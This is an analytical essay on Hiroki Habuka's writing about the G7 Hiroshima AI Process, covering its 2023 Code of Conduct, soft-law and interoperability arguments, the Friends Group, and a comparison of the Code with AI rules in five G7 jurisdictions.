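# Hiroki Habuka on the G7 Hiroshima AI Process and its 2023 outcomes

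## Habuka and what the G7 agreed in 2023

The Hiroshima AI Process is the Group of Seven's (G7) joint work on governing advanced AI. The G7 consists of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the European Union also takes part. Japan held the presidency in 2023, G7 leaders launched the process that May, and by December their digital ministers had endorsed a policy package with four elements. The most practical is a Code of Conduct, which lists 11 actions that the G7 asks developers of the most advanced AI systems to take voluntarily. Hiroki Habuka, a Japanese lawyer and former official, has written about the process since its first weeks. He has argued that the Code could help different countries' AI rules work together, but also that its 2023 text was not specific enough to guide companies well.

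Habuka is a research professor at Kyoto University's Graduate School of Law and has written for years for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington. According to his CSIS biography, he was deputy director for global digital governance at Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), and a lead author of its white papers on "agile governance", the idea that governments should keep revising rules instead of fixing them in advance. By March 2025 he was representative director of the AI Governance Association, a group of nearly 100 mostly Japanese companies that share practices and draft policy recommendations. He has since become a senior policy fellow on AI in Japan's Cabinet Office. CSIS's *Japan's Take on AI Sovereignty with Hiroki Habuka* lists him as a former associate of the think tank.

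Habuka's biographies list no part in negotiating the Hiroshima texts. In a 2025 CSIS interview, *Unpacking Japan's AI Policy with Hiroki Habuka*, he said that a different ministry, Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC), led the negotiations. MIC official Yoichi Iida chaired the working group that agreed on the principles and the Code, according to his conference biography (Informa, *Yoichi Iida*). METI co-hosted the final ministers' meeting, but by then Habuka was publishing at CSIS, where his first report on Japan's AI policy and its G7 presidency had appeared in February 2023.

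### From the May summit to the December framework

The process began with a few sentences in the G7's Hiroshima communiqué of May 2023. The leaders told their ministers to set up a working group on generative AI (systems that produce text, images and other content) and to hold discussions by the end of the year. The ministers were to work with the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose 2019 AI principles the G7 later built on, and with the Global Partnership on AI, an international public-private body. The leaders suggested topics such as copyright, transparency and disinformation, but did not mention a code of conduct.

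That idea had emerged by 7 September 2023, when the ministers met by video. They had a background report, the OECD's *G7 Hiroshima Process on Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2023), which collects G7 members' answers to a questionnaire and describes trends from the first half of 2023. False information and the manipulation of public opinion were the members' main concerns in a survey the Japanese government conducted during the talks, according to the Yomiuri Shimbun story *G7 agrees on AI-related guidelines at ministerial meeting* (Asia News Network, 2023). The ministers' 7 September statement committed their governments to writing a code for developers and listed ten draft principles for it.

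The first principle in the September draft was about safety measures before deployment, but the final October text extended it to the whole life of a system. The second principle was strengthened by removing the words "endeavor to". The tenth was weakened, from "alignment with" recognized technical standards to adoption of standards "where appropriate". The draft had no eleventh principle because the ministers were still considering copyright and data protection. The detailed text of that principle in the Code was among the softest, with organizations mostly "encouraged" to act where other items use "should".

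In their statement of 30 October 2023, two days before the United Kingdom's AI Safety Summit, the G7 leaders welcomed the finished Code and 11 matching principles for developers, and called on companies to commit to the Code. They also told their ministers to complete a wider framework by the end of the year. On 1 December the ministers endorsed the Hiroshima AI Process Comprehensive Policy Framework (the Comprehensive Framework). Junji Suzuki, the Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, chaired the session, according to his ministry's *Results of the G7 Digital Technology Ministers’ Meeting* (2023).

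Seven months was quick for a text that seven governments and the EU all had to accept, but the speed left the text less specific. The Government of Japan (2024) explained that the drafters kept the wording somewhat abstract so that parties with different views could agree on it. Yutaka Matsuo, the University of Tokyo engineer who chaired the government's AI Strategy Council, thought it was a great achievement that the Code contained as much detail as it did.

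### Four elements, 12 principles and 11 actions

The G7 ministers' statement of 1 December 2023 names the four elements of the Comprehensive Framework:

1. the OECD's background report on generative AI;
2. the Guiding Principles, 12 general principles for everyone who develops, provides or uses advanced AI;
3. the Code of Conduct, for organizations that develop advanced AI systems;
4. project-based cooperation, such as an international contest for ideas to counter disinformation.

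None of the documents defines "advanced AI systems" precisely. The phrase covers the most advanced foundation models (large general-purpose models on which others build products) and generative AI systems, with no threshold for size or computing power. *Shaping Global AI Governance*, a Microsoft-supported CSIS paper that Habuka wrote in May 2024 with the legal scholar David Socol de la Osa, suggests that the G7 probably left the term open so that it could keep up with the technology. The open definition also means that a company has to judge for itself whether its system counts.

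The Guiding Principles and the Code overlap almost entirely. The Code's 11 actions have essentially the same headings as the first 11 principles, and the Code adds a few paragraphs of detail for developers under each. The December document, the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for All AI Actors*, extends those 11 principles to deployers and users "when and as relevant and appropriate", but states that only developers can apply some of them.

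It then adds a twelfth principle, on trustworthy and responsible use. This principle calls on people and organizations to improve their own digital literacy and, where appropriate, that of others, and encourages them to share information about emerging risks. The Code has no matching action, partly because the leaders had welcomed it a month before the twelfth principle appeared. However, action 9 of the Code already calls on developers to support digital literacy programs, and action 4 covers sharing information.

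The G7 published the actions as a single ungrouped list. Habuka and Socol de la Osa (2025) sort them into three groups they devised themselves in *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, the journal version of their report.

| Group | Action | What the G7 asks developers to do |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management and governance | 1 | Identify, evaluate and reduce risks throughout a system's life, including by testing before release |
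| Risk management and governance | 2 | Watch for vulnerabilities, incidents and misuse after release, and make it easier for outsiders to report them, for example with bounties |
| Risk management and governance | 5 | Write, apply and disclose policies on AI governance, risk management and privacy |
| Risk management and governance | 6 | Secure model weights (the learned numbers that make a model work), algorithms, servers and data against intruders and insiders |
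| Risk management and governance | 7 | Where technically feasible, help users recognize AI-generated content, for example with watermarks |
| Risk management and governance | 11 | Manage the quality of training data and protect personal data and intellectual property |
| Stakeholder engagement | 3 | Report publicly what systems can and cannot do, and which uses are appropriate |
| Stakeholder engagement | 4 | Share information about risks and incidents with industry, governments, civil society and academia |
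| Ethical and societal considerations | 8 | Give priority to research and investment that reduce societal, safety and security risks |
| Ethical and societal considerations | 9 | Give priority to AI that addresses problems such as climate change, global health and education |
| Ethical and societal considerations | 10 | Help to develop international technical standards, and adopt them where appropriate |

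More than half of the actions fall in the first group, which fairly reflects the Code's emphasis. Some of the placements are debatable. Watermarks exist mainly to inform the public, so action 7 could equally go under stakeholder engagement, and technical standards are an odd fit for ethics. The twelfth principle, which has no counterpart in the Code, goes under stakeholder engagement in their scheme.

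### What actions 1 and 3 require of a company

Action 1, on testing and reducing risk, is the longest item in the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*. Developers should combine internal tests with independent external ones, using methods such as red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail or cause harm. They should test in secure environments and at several points in a system's life, especially before release. They should fix the problems they find, try to keep a traceable record of datasets, processes and decisions, and keep technical documentation up to date.

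The text also names seven kinds of risk that deserve attention:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- offensive cyber capabilities, such as finding and exploiting software flaws;
- dangers to health and safety, including control of physical systems and interference with critical infrastructure;
- models that copy themselves or train other models;
- harms to individuals and communities, such as bias, discrimination and breaches of privacy law;
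- threats to democratic values and human rights, including through disinformation;
- a single event that sets off a chain reaction affecting as much as a whole city or field of activity.

The list is fairly demanding for a voluntary document from 2023, and it covers both catastrophic and everyday risks. But the company decides nearly everything about how to follow it. The company should attend to the seven risks "as appropriate", and its tests should help to ensure that systems do not pose "unreasonable risks", which the Code does not define. The Code also sets no minimum number of tests and no rule about who counts as independent.

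There is also no specified test result that should stop a release. Suppose a developer finds that its new model gives a novice some help in making a dangerous pathogen. Under action 1, the developer should have looked for this problem, and it should now reduce the risk and document what it did. The developer then decides whether the remaining help is small enough to release the model. The preamble comes closest to setting a limit. It says that organizations should not develop or deploy systems that pose substantial risks to safety, security and human rights, but it doesn't explain how to tell when a risk is substantial.

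Under Action 3, developers should publish a transparency report for every significant new release and keep it current. The suggested contents are details of the safety, security and human rights evaluations, the system's capacities and significant limitations, an assessment of its effects on society (such as bias or loss of privacy), and the results of red-teaming. The report should be clear enough for businesses and individuals to interpret the system's output and use it properly.

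Here too, the listed contents are only examples. The company decides which releases are "significant" and what information is "meaningful", and the Code sets no format, length or deadline. One developer could publish a hundred pages of test results and another a short summary, and both could plausibly say they had followed action 3, leaving readers little basis for comparing the two systems. The Code also names nobody to check whether a report is accurate, though the G7 promised to develop monitoring tools. In February 2025, the OECD launched a questionnaire in which companies describe how they apply the Code.

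### Soft law, agile governance and interoperability

The Code is soft law, meaning guidance or standards that carry no legal sanction but may still shape conduct. Habuka and Socol de la Osa describe several ways it can do so. A company may follow the Code as good corporate governance, or to prepare for binding rules it expects later. Two businesses can refer to it in a contract. A court can take it into account when deciding whether a developer was careless.

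Legislators can also give a voluntary standard some legal force. In the 2025 interview, Habuka gave the example of the EU's AI Act, under which a company that meets certain European standards is presumed to comply. He said most guidance in Japan has so far served only as reference material, although following it sometimes lowers the risk of a civil suit.

How much influence this gives the Code is an open question, and the two versions of the report differ slightly on it. The 2024 CSIS version states that the Code has significant practical influence, while the journal version makes the safer claim that such documents "can" have it.

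In slides for a Japanese government panel, *「責任あるアジャイル・ガバナンス」における国家公務員の役割* (on the role of civil servants in "responsible agile governance"), Habuka (2026) defines agile governance as a model in which many stakeholders use dialogue and data to keep evaluating and improving both the goals of governance and the system itself. This goes further than a preference for soft law. METI gave a practical reason for agile governance in a 2021 white paper, arguing that government would struggle to keep pace with AI and should therefore offer non-binding guidance, develop it in discussion with those affected and update it continually.

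The Code has much of this character. The G7 calls it a "living document" and promises to review it in consultation with stakeholders. So in approving of the Code's form, Habuka is approving of an approach he had already helped to set out for the Japanese government. But by the standard of agile governance, the Code lacks any mechanism for revision. The G7 will update it "as necessary", without a set date or stated trigger.

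Habuka's case for the Code rests mostly on the last of the three ideas, interoperability. National rules are interoperable when compliance in one country counts or helps in another, even if the rules are not identical. Two countries' systems would be interoperable on testing, for example, if a developer could test a model once and use the same report to satisfy a legal duty in one and a voluntary guideline in the other. The G7 had this aim from the beginning. In May 2023 its leaders stressed interoperability between AI governance frameworks while accepting that members' approaches and policy instruments might vary, and the ministers repeated the point in December in nearly the same words. The Code's preamble likewise lets each jurisdiction implement the actions in its own way.

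## Why he thought the G7 process mattered

In February 2023, before Japan's G7 presidency had produced any results, Habuka's CSIS report *Japan's Approach to AI Regulation* defined interoperability strictly, to mean that companies could use a certification or impact assessment from one country in another. He considered this the most ambitious of three possible steps. The easiest was for countries to share AI incidents and good practices, so that they could base rules on actual harms. International standards could then generalize the practices that worked. Interoperability would come later, and he thought it was too early to discuss the details while most of the rules were still drafts.

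He expected the G7 members to begin their discussion divided. France, Germany and Italy (under the EU's draft AI Act) and Canada (with its own bill) were moving toward comprehensive laws with sanctions. Japan, the United Kingdom and, for the time being, the United States preferred guidance and rules for particular sectors. Habuka thought the two groups were closer than they looked. Both took their goals from the OECD's principles, and even the draft laws left most practical questions open, such as how to explain an algorithm in plain language. The G7 could therefore work on a common understanding of good practice. He did not foresee the presidency's main product, a code of conduct for companies, which was not among his three steps.

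### What he found in the summit texts

CSIS published Habuka's analysis of the Hiroshima summit, *The Path to Trustworthy AI*, on 6 June 2023, about two weeks after the summit ended. It is a close reading of the leaders' communiqué and of a declaration the digital ministers had issued shortly before. Such documents show what governments were willing to agree to in writing, but they are weak evidence of what those governments would do next.

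His main finding was that the G7 wanted its members' rules to work together, not to be identical. He quoted the leaders as declaring that "the common vision and goal of trustworthy AI may vary across G7 members". This cuts the quotation too short, because in the communiqué only the members' approaches may vary, while the goal is common. The error matters little in the commentary, where Habuka introduces the point correctly in his own words, but it matters more for his later claims about values.

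The members had also agreed that rules should be "risk-based", and Habuka warned that the term had at least two meanings. The EU's AI Act sorts systems into four categories according to their purpose and who uses them. Under the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an organization assesses each system by how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. A program that ranks job applicants, for example, is high-risk under the EU approach because of its purpose. Under the NIST approach, a company would estimate how often that particular program makes mistakes and how much they matter. Habuka suspected that the members shared little more than the general principle that regulation should be necessary and proportional, in which case their agreement on "risk-based" rules did not commit them to much.

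Habuka also concluded, from the risks the G7 chose to mention, that it was more worried about harmful content than about risks inherent in the technology, such as systems whose behavior people cannot predict or explain. The communiqué covers online harassment, hate, threats to children and foreign disinformation, and the ministers added the misuse of AI to undermine democracy or suppress free expression. His conclusion seems right, and the Japanese government's later survey of G7 members supports it.

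Both documents supported international technical standards, but neither explicitly linked them to regulation. Two countries with different laws can use the same standard to measure a system's accuracy, but unless their regulators and liability rules recognize that standard, a company that meets it may still have to prove its compliance separately in each country. Habuka therefore wanted governments to support standards and also discuss how they fit together with regulations.

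Habuka concluded that it was "not entirely clear" what cooperation might add to national policies and existing international partnerships. He found the more concrete ideas in other parts of the documents, including a new body for cross-border data flows and a passage in which the ministers endorsed agile governance.

### How much the October and December texts fixed

The later texts answered his doubt about cooperation best, since neither the Code nor the joint projects existed in June.

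They also covered risks well beyond harmful content, such as weapons and cyberattacks, but the Code's list still omits ordinary unreliability. In their May 2024 CSIS report, Habuka and Socol de la Osa recommended that a future version add "hallucinations", the false statements that AI systems produce.

The term "risk-based" remained ambiguous. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb's memorandum *G7 Leaders Publish AI Code of Conduct* notes that the Code emphasizes a risk-based approach to some of its actions, but the Code does not define that approach. In practice, the Code's approach is closer to the NIST meaning, since each developer assesses its own systems. In 2024, Habuka and Socol de la Osa were still asking for a way to sort systems by potential harm.

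The gap between standards and regulation also remained, and it was probably the most important one for interoperability in Habuka's original sense. Action 10 of the Code encourages companies to use standards, but no government promised to accept adherence to a standard as proof that a company had complied with its law.

### Three reasons for the G7's weight

By May 2024 Habuka was much more confident. In the CSIS report, he and Socol de la Osa asked what the Hiroshima AI Process could add to other international efforts, and gave three reasons for its importance to global rules:

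- The G7 countries took part in all the other main initiatives: the AI Safety Summit, the United Nations' AI Advisory Body and the Council of Europe's AI treaty.
- They had about 26.4 percent of world GDP in 2023 and were home to most companies developing advanced AI.
- They are all democracies, so they can build on common values.

Taking part in every forum should help the G7 carry ideas from one to another, but it doesn't guarantee influence. It also doesn't explain why governments that attend all the meetings should do this work in the G7 rather than elsewhere. The case for using the G7 therefore has to rest on the other two reasons.

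The GDP figure isn't very persuasive on its own, because nearly three quarters of the world economy is outside the group. It also understates how far G7 members' rules reach, since it excludes most EU countries and the AI Act applies in all of them. The location of developers is a better argument. If most of them are in the G7, a handful of governments could spare them much duplicated testing and paperwork by agreeing on common terms.

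The evidence for where developers are based is thin, however. In the journal version, Habuka and Socol de la Osa cite a Techopedia list of leading countries, which is an odd source for a statement about companies. The statement was plausible in 2024, but China has since become more prominent in AI. In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek drew worldwide attention with a powerful, cheap model. *Five Asean countries join China-led AI group* (Starr, 2026) reports that the Global AI Index published in December 2025 ranked the United States first, China second and Singapore third; of these, only the United States is in the G7.

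The G7 differs from other forums mainly in that its members are all democracies. Habuka and Socol de la Osa contrast it with the UN and the AI Safety Summit, which include nondemocratic states, and expect the Hiroshima texts to support human rights, democracy and the rule of law as well as safety. But their own description of the Bletchley Declaration, which came out of the 2023 summit, complicates this contrast, because the declaration also covers human rights, fairness and privacy, and China endorsed it. Governments with very different political systems can evidently endorse the same wording, so the G7's advantage, if it has one, would be that its members mean roughly the same thing by it.

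### China and the Friends Group

The G7 is a group of democracies that does not include China, which is a serious objection to treating its texts as a basis for global rules. China has leading developers and has had its own binding measures on generative AI since August 2023. Some of the risks in the Code also cross borders easily. A model could help people make a biological weapon whether or not its developer was in a G7 country.

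Inviting China doesn't guarantee its agreement. Habuka and Socol de la Osa record in a footnote that China took part in the ministerial discussions at the next AI summit, in Seoul in May 2024, but declined to sign the resulting statement. So the G7 may have given up less than it appears by working without China, though this leaves it with no influence of its own over Chinese developers.

Japan extended the process through the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group, which Prime Minister Fumio Kishida announced at an OECD meeting on 2 May 2024. Habuka and Socol de la Osa saw the group as a way the Code could serve as a model for countries outside the G7. The group has grown steadily. The dates and numbers below come from three pages published by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications: *News & Updates*, *Latest Update on the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group and Partners' Community*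 (2025) and *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting* (2026).

| Date | Members, including the EU | New members since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 (launch) | 49 | |
| December 2024 | 55 | Kenya, Brunei, Nigeria, Israel, Cambodia, Viet Nam |
| October 2025 | 58 | Malaysia, Indonesia, Egypt |
| March 2026 | 66 | Eight more, including Peru and Switzerland |

This is a respectable record. The group began with mostly OECD countries, and almost all the countries that joined in its first 18 months were from Asia, Africa or the Middle East. India is also a member. But joining requires very little of a government. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications describes the group as a voluntary framework of countries "supporting the spirit" of the process, which is a much weaker commitment than adopting the Code in national law. When the group met in Tokyo in March 2026, 34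 of the 66 members took part, and Brazil attended as an observer.

The Friends Group's growth has also weakened the democratic argument. Its members include Viet Nam and Laos, which are one-party states, and Brunei and the United Arab Emirates, which are monarchies whose rulers hold most of the power. The group can't really have the broad membership that the G7 lacks and still be a group of democracies.

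China now has its own organization. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). Unlike the Friends Group, it will be a formal intergovernmental organization with a headquarters, as the Chinese state news agency Xinhua reported in *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Six of the founders Starr names were on the Friends Group's October 2025 list: Cambodia, Indonesia, Kenya, Laos, Malaysia and Serbia. Brazil, the observer in Tokyo, is also a founder.

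These governments may see no contradiction. An Indonesian minister told reporters that the Chinese organization and a US-led semiconductor initiative were "not necessarily at odds". Still, the overlap shows that membership in the Friends Group is a poor guide to which rules a country will eventually follow. The group has brought the G7 texts many more supporters, but that doesn't resolve the objection about China.

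### From shared values to diverse values

In January 2025, President Trump repealed his predecessor's executive order on AI. In February, two G7 members, the United States and the United Kingdom, declined to sign the joint statement of the AI Action Summit in Paris. Asked about Japan's international role in the March 2025 CSIS interview, Habuka conceded that these events might look like a slowdown in global rulemaking, but he denied that they undermined the broader trend toward harmonization or collaboration that Japan had promoted.

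Habuka thought the G7 process mattered because regulation in every country fails to keep up with the technology and with the diversity of social values, and somebody has to fill the gap. In his simplified picture, the United States leaves this to the market, the EU writes more rules, and Japan relies on companies' voluntary efforts, supported by government guidance and shared information about serious risks.

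This is a weak argument for convergence. Countries that share a problem can still respond to it differently, and Habuka had just described three different responses. Earlier in the same interview, he had also listed the US repeal and the mood in Paris among the reasons Japan had dropped the idea of new rules for powerful models, so these events had affected policy in at least one G7 country. A month before, he had written in CSIS's *New Government Policy Shows Japan Favors a Light Touch for AI Regulation* that Japan, like its American and European allies, was "hitting the brakes" on regulation.

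His claim holds up better if it is only about voluntary cooperation. The timeline in *Hiroshima AI Process*, by CAIDP, a civil society group in the Friends Group's community of partner organizations, shows Italy, Canada and France each reaffirming the process during their G7 presidencies. But the emphasis had shifted by June 2025, when the leaders cited the process mainly as a source of trust for their new plan to speed up AI adoption. Security has since returned to the agenda. According to 春夏冬 (2026), in *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢*, the G7 digital ministers discussed the safety of the most advanced AI on 20 October 2026, and the chair's statement left open the option of creating a high-level expert group. The forum has clearly survived, but whether members' rules are getting closer is a separate question.

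By October 2025 Habuka had a new argument for the importance of Japan's approach. CSIS's *Japan’s Agile AI Governance in Action* contrasts it with the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025. That plan aims for global technological dominance. It calls for removing references to diversity, equity and inclusion and to climate change from the NIST framework, and for the government to buy AI that pursues "objective truth". The United States would then promote these standards to its allies along with its technology, which Habuka called the export of American values. He wrote that Japan seeks interoperability on the premise of "diverse values" and does not aim to export "universal" ones.

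The contrast is a little too flattering to Japan. Habuka is right that the Japanese policy documents he discusses don't try to keep particular ideologies out of AI output, but Japanese politicians do care about political content. He recounted in the March CSIS interview that members of the Diet (Japan's parliament) complained that DeepSeek reportedly described the Senkaku Islands as Chinese territory. Prime Minister Shigeru Ishiba responded by pointing to planned legislation that would allow official guidance first and stricter measures if necessary.

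More importantly, the "diverse values" account fits poorly with what Habuka wrote in 2024, when he gave shared democratic values as one of three reasons the G7 was important. He and Socol de la Osa wanted the G7 to encourage wider adoption of its principles, "even in regions with differing political or cultural contexts". That is hard to distinguish from exporting values, although it would be done by persuasion and without a sales package.

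The two positions can be partly reconciled. The October report still lists the rule of law, human rights and democracy among the fundamental values in Japanese policy. Its clearest example of a real difference in values is cultural. Habuka suggests that Europeans see AI strictly as a tool and so worry about it judging people, while the Japanese are more comfortable with AI as something like an equal. Countries could agree on democracy and still disagree about that. He also hinted at this view in 2023, when he wrote that the meaning of principles such as fairness depends on geographical and ethical context. But his argument depends on distinguishing the values countries must share from those that may differ, and he does not say which are which.

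The G7's own wording fits his earlier account better. CSIS's *Advancing the Hiroshima AI Process Code of Conduct* quotes the 2023 communiqué as tying interoperability to a common goal "in line with our shared democratic values". *Japan’s Hybrid Approach to AI Governance*, from the US research organization NBR, describes the process as setting out shared global values while respecting differences in regulation. Habuka probably changed his emphasis because it had become harder to appeal to common values when Washington was pursuing values that not all other members shared and the Friends Group included one-party states.

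His idea of interoperability became looser. In February 2023 it meant that one country would accept another's certificate or assessment, and anyone could check whether it did. In October 2025 it meant an international order in which different systems and values "coexist and interlink". The CSIS report counts the Hiroshima principles, the Code and the monitoring of its use as a success, but none of these makes one country's certificate valid in another. Work on the stricter version is still at an early stage. The Friends Group's plan for 2026 includes a study of how the OECD's reporting framework fits with national ones, and Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *「広島AIプロセス・フレンズグループ アクションプラン2026」の概要* lists the ministry itself, Singapore's media regulator and a preparatory school as the three participants.

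## Comparing the Code with rules in five G7 jurisdictions

Habuka's most detailed evidence about the Code comes from a study he wrote with Socol de la Osa. They compared the Code's 11 actions with AI documents from Canada, the EU, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and found "a high degree of interoperability". CSIS published the study in May 2024, and the journal *Cambridge Forum on AI* published a revised version in February 2025.

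The CSIS version acknowledges "generous support from Microsoft". In the journal version, Habuka and Socol de la Osa declare no funding and describe the article as an update of the CSIS report, but don't mention Microsoft. Both statements could be accurate if Microsoft supported only the CSIS publication, but someone who reads only the journal version won't learn that a company with a stake in the subject backed the original. Microsoft would save money if one set of tests satisfied several governments, and it endorsed one of the five documents compared. None of this shows that the support affected the findings, and readers can check the matches in the annex.

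### Five documents and 55 cells

The annex has a row for each action and a column for each jurisdiction. Each cell lists the parts of a national document that the authors think correspond to that action. They chose one document per jurisdiction:

| Jurisdiction | Document | Date | Status | Actions with no match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Voluntary Code of Conduct for advanced generative AI | September 2023 | Voluntary | 8, 9 |
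| EU | AI Act | July 2024 | Binding law | None |
| Japan | AI Guidelines for Business | April 2024 | Voluntary | None |
| United Kingdom | Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety | October 2023 | Voluntary | 9 |
| United States | Voluntary Commitments for Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI | July 2023 | Voluntary | 11 |

The comparison covers 11 actions in five jurisdictions, for a total of 55 cells. Four are blank, and the other 51, or 93 percent, show a match. The gaps concern safety research (action 8), AI for global problems (action 9), and data quality, privacy and intellectual property (action 11). A blank cell means only that the document chosen for that jurisdiction doesn't cover the action. The United States has copyright law, for example, but the companies' pledges to the White House don't cover the subject.

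The choice of documents makes agreement more likely. For Canada, the paper uses a voluntary code rather than the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA), the bill then before Parliament. For the United States, it uses the pledges rather than President Biden's executive order. These choices are sensible because both documents, like the Code, address developers of advanced AI. But they mean that four of the five columns compare the Code with another voluntary text, which reveals little about how the Code fits with law.

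The American, Canadian and British documents all appeared before the G7 released the finished Code on 30 October 2023, so the Code can't have shaped them. They may have had some influence on the Code. According to the annex, the American pledges mention working toward a strong international code of conduct. The similarities probably reflect ideas that the same governments and companies were discussing throughout 2023.

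### What a filled cell can hide

Japan's column is complete because the country's guidelines incorporated the G7 principles. The entries have the same numbers and titles as the Code's actions, and the definition of advanced AI systems is also the same. So 11 of the 51 matches are between the G7 text and a copy of it. They are good evidence that Japan adopted the text, but not that it had independently reached the same view.

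The EU's match for action 9, on AI for global problems, is much weaker than it looks. The cell lists four provisions of the AI Act:

- Article 1(1), a purpose clause that mentions environmental protection;
- Article 59, which sets conditions for reusing personal data in supervised test environments;
- Article 95(2)(b), on voluntary codes of conduct that cover AI's own environmental impact;
- Article 112, on the European Commission's periodic reviews of the Act.

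None of them requires a developer to work on climate change or health.

The EU column also mixes two sets of rules. The annex's stated subject is general-purpose AI, meaning models that can perform many different tasks, but many of the articles it lists apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. A developer does not fall under those articles just by releasing a general-purpose model.

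Some entries seem to match the Code only in their wording. The content authentication cell lists the CE mark, which labels products that meet EU rules and has nothing to do with watermarking AI output. The information sharing cell lists the Act's provisions on "notifying authorities", the offices that approve product-testing bodies. Both cells also contain proper matches, on marking AI output and reporting serious incidents respectively, so these mistakes don't change the count.

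The American column lists the same pledge, to work toward sharing information about risks among companies and governments, for three of the Code's actions. The pledge fits action 4, on information sharing, but only loosely matches action 5, on governance policies, and action 10, on technical standards.

The row for Action 10, on technical standards, is the weakest overall. Canada's entry is just "Premise", which is not one of its code's numbered commitments, and the British entry is a section on model reporting and information sharing. This works against the paper's conclusion, because common technical standards would do the most to help a single test be accepted in several countries.

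A stricter count still shows a lot of overlap. Without Japan's column, 40 of the 44 cells have a match. Removing the five loosest matches (the EU on action 9, Canada and the United Kingdom on action 10, and the United States on actions 5 and 10) leaves 35 of the 44, or about 80 percent. Other readers would judge some matches differently, but the five jurisdictions were clearly asking developers to address many of the same issues.

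### What the overlap means for a developer

The annex lists a counterpart to the Code's red-teaming provision in all five jurisdictions. The American companies pledged internal and external red-teaming, the British document has a section on it, and Canada's code covers it under safety, fairness and robustness. Japan's guidelines repeat action 1 of the Code. Article 55 of the AI Act legally requires developers to evaluate general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". A developer's red-teaming of a new model could therefore produce useful evidence for all five.

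But the annex doesn't show that any government would accept the report. Acceptance depends on what the report must contain, who may carry out the tests and when the developer must submit it. The annex also counts an EU rule and a voluntary American pledge as one match each, although the EU can fine the developer for a bad report and an American company that breaks its pledge mainly risks its reputation.

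The documents also cover different systems. Canada's code covers only generative AI, while the AI Act covers any model that is general enough. The British document covers models that match or exceed the most advanced ones available, and the annex gives no definition for the United States. A general-purpose model less capable than the most advanced ones could fall under EU law but outside the British guidance.

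The annex therefore shows interoperability only in a weak sense. The Code and the national documents cover similar subjects, and a company could probably follow the Code without breaking any of them. The annex doesn't show that compliance in one country counts in another, which is what Habuka meant by interoperability in February 2023. "Compatibility", which the authors also use for this analysis, would have been a better term for their main finding. In the March 2025 CSIS interview, Habuka made the more modest claim that his research had found the principles "well-aligned" with each country's policies.

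Similar overlap extends beyond the G7. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act* compares the AI laws of Japan, the EU and South Korea, which is not a G7 member. It finds that all three share broad goals, such as transparency, fairness and safety, but differ deeply in the legal means of achieving them.

### How a voluntary code can gain force

Habuka and Socol de la Osa see four ways the Code can influence companies besides adoption into law: corporate practice, anticipation of regulation, contracts and liability rulings. For example, a hospital buying an AI system could contractually require the supplier to follow the Code, which would make ignoring it a breach of contract.

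All four routes are plausible, and the paper cites general research on the influence of soft law. But it cites no contract or court ruling that used the Code, and its footnote for the claims about contracts and liability refers to the G7 ministers' statement. The four routes are therefore hypotheses about the Code, and they may not all work at once. Anticipation, for instance, depends on companies believing that a law is coming, so it should have weakened as governments retreated from regulation in 2025.

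Japan has the best example of a voluntary text gaining practical force. Kyoko Yoshinaga, a Keio University scholar writing for NBR, reports that the government's Digital Agency issued procurement guidance in May 2025 that applies the common principles of the AI Guidelines for Business to public contracts. Suppliers that want government work therefore have a commercial reason to follow the guidelines, even though they impose no penalty. The guidelines also include the G7 principles, so the Hiroshima texts could affect public contracts too. But the procurement guidance may not cover the G7 principles, because the common principles are not necessarily the ones written for advanced AI.

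### Are Japanese companies unusually compliant?

In the March 2025 interview, Habuka agreed with his host, Gregory Allen, that government encouragement often works well on Japanese companies. He said people sometimes worry that the companies are "too compliant". According to Habuka, a government report had similarly warned that new regulation might have too strong a chilling effect on them.

He knows these companies well from METI and the AI Governance Association. But he made this remark in passing, without figures on how many companies follow guidelines or a comparison with other countries. Any new rules would also apply to his association's members, so he has an interest in the matter.

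Yoshinaga independently gives a similar account and explains it better. In her view, companies expect that ignoring a guideline could damage their reputation, lose them government support or lead to stricter regulation. Leading companies also often sit on the commissions that write the guidelines, which commits them to the result. She gives no compliance rates either. But if she is right, Japanese soft law works partly because a ministry with real influence over companies backs it, whereas the G7 has no such body.

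The remark therefore supports the Code in Japan more than elsewhere. Allen joked that excessive compliance was "not a problem we have in the United States", where several of the most important developers are based. Even in Japan, willingness to comply isn't always enough, because startups often lack the resources for robust safety measures, as Habuka noted in the same interview. A vague code also suits companies badly if they can't act without clear rules, and Habuka said such companies will struggle when technology changes quickly.

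### Japan chose a lighter law

Adoption into law is the remaining way for the Code to gain force. Habuka and Socol de la Osa suggested a possible route for each jurisdiction but made no firm predictions. They counted a reference to the Code, formal incorporation, or consistent content as adoption. Consistent content is too easy a test, because almost any law on advanced AI will cover testing, security and transparency, and so could pass even if its drafters had never read the Code. A reference or formal incorporation would be much better evidence that the Code had influenced the law.

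By that standard, the clearest success is Japan's AI Guidelines for Business, which already included the G7 principles when Habuka and his co-author were writing. In February 2024, the ruling Liberal Democratic Party had also outlined a Basic Law for the Promotion of Responsible AI. It would have required developers of powerful models to take seven measures, including outside checks for vulnerabilities and disclosure of model specifications. Habuka and his co-author thought the Code could help guide companies in carrying out these measures.

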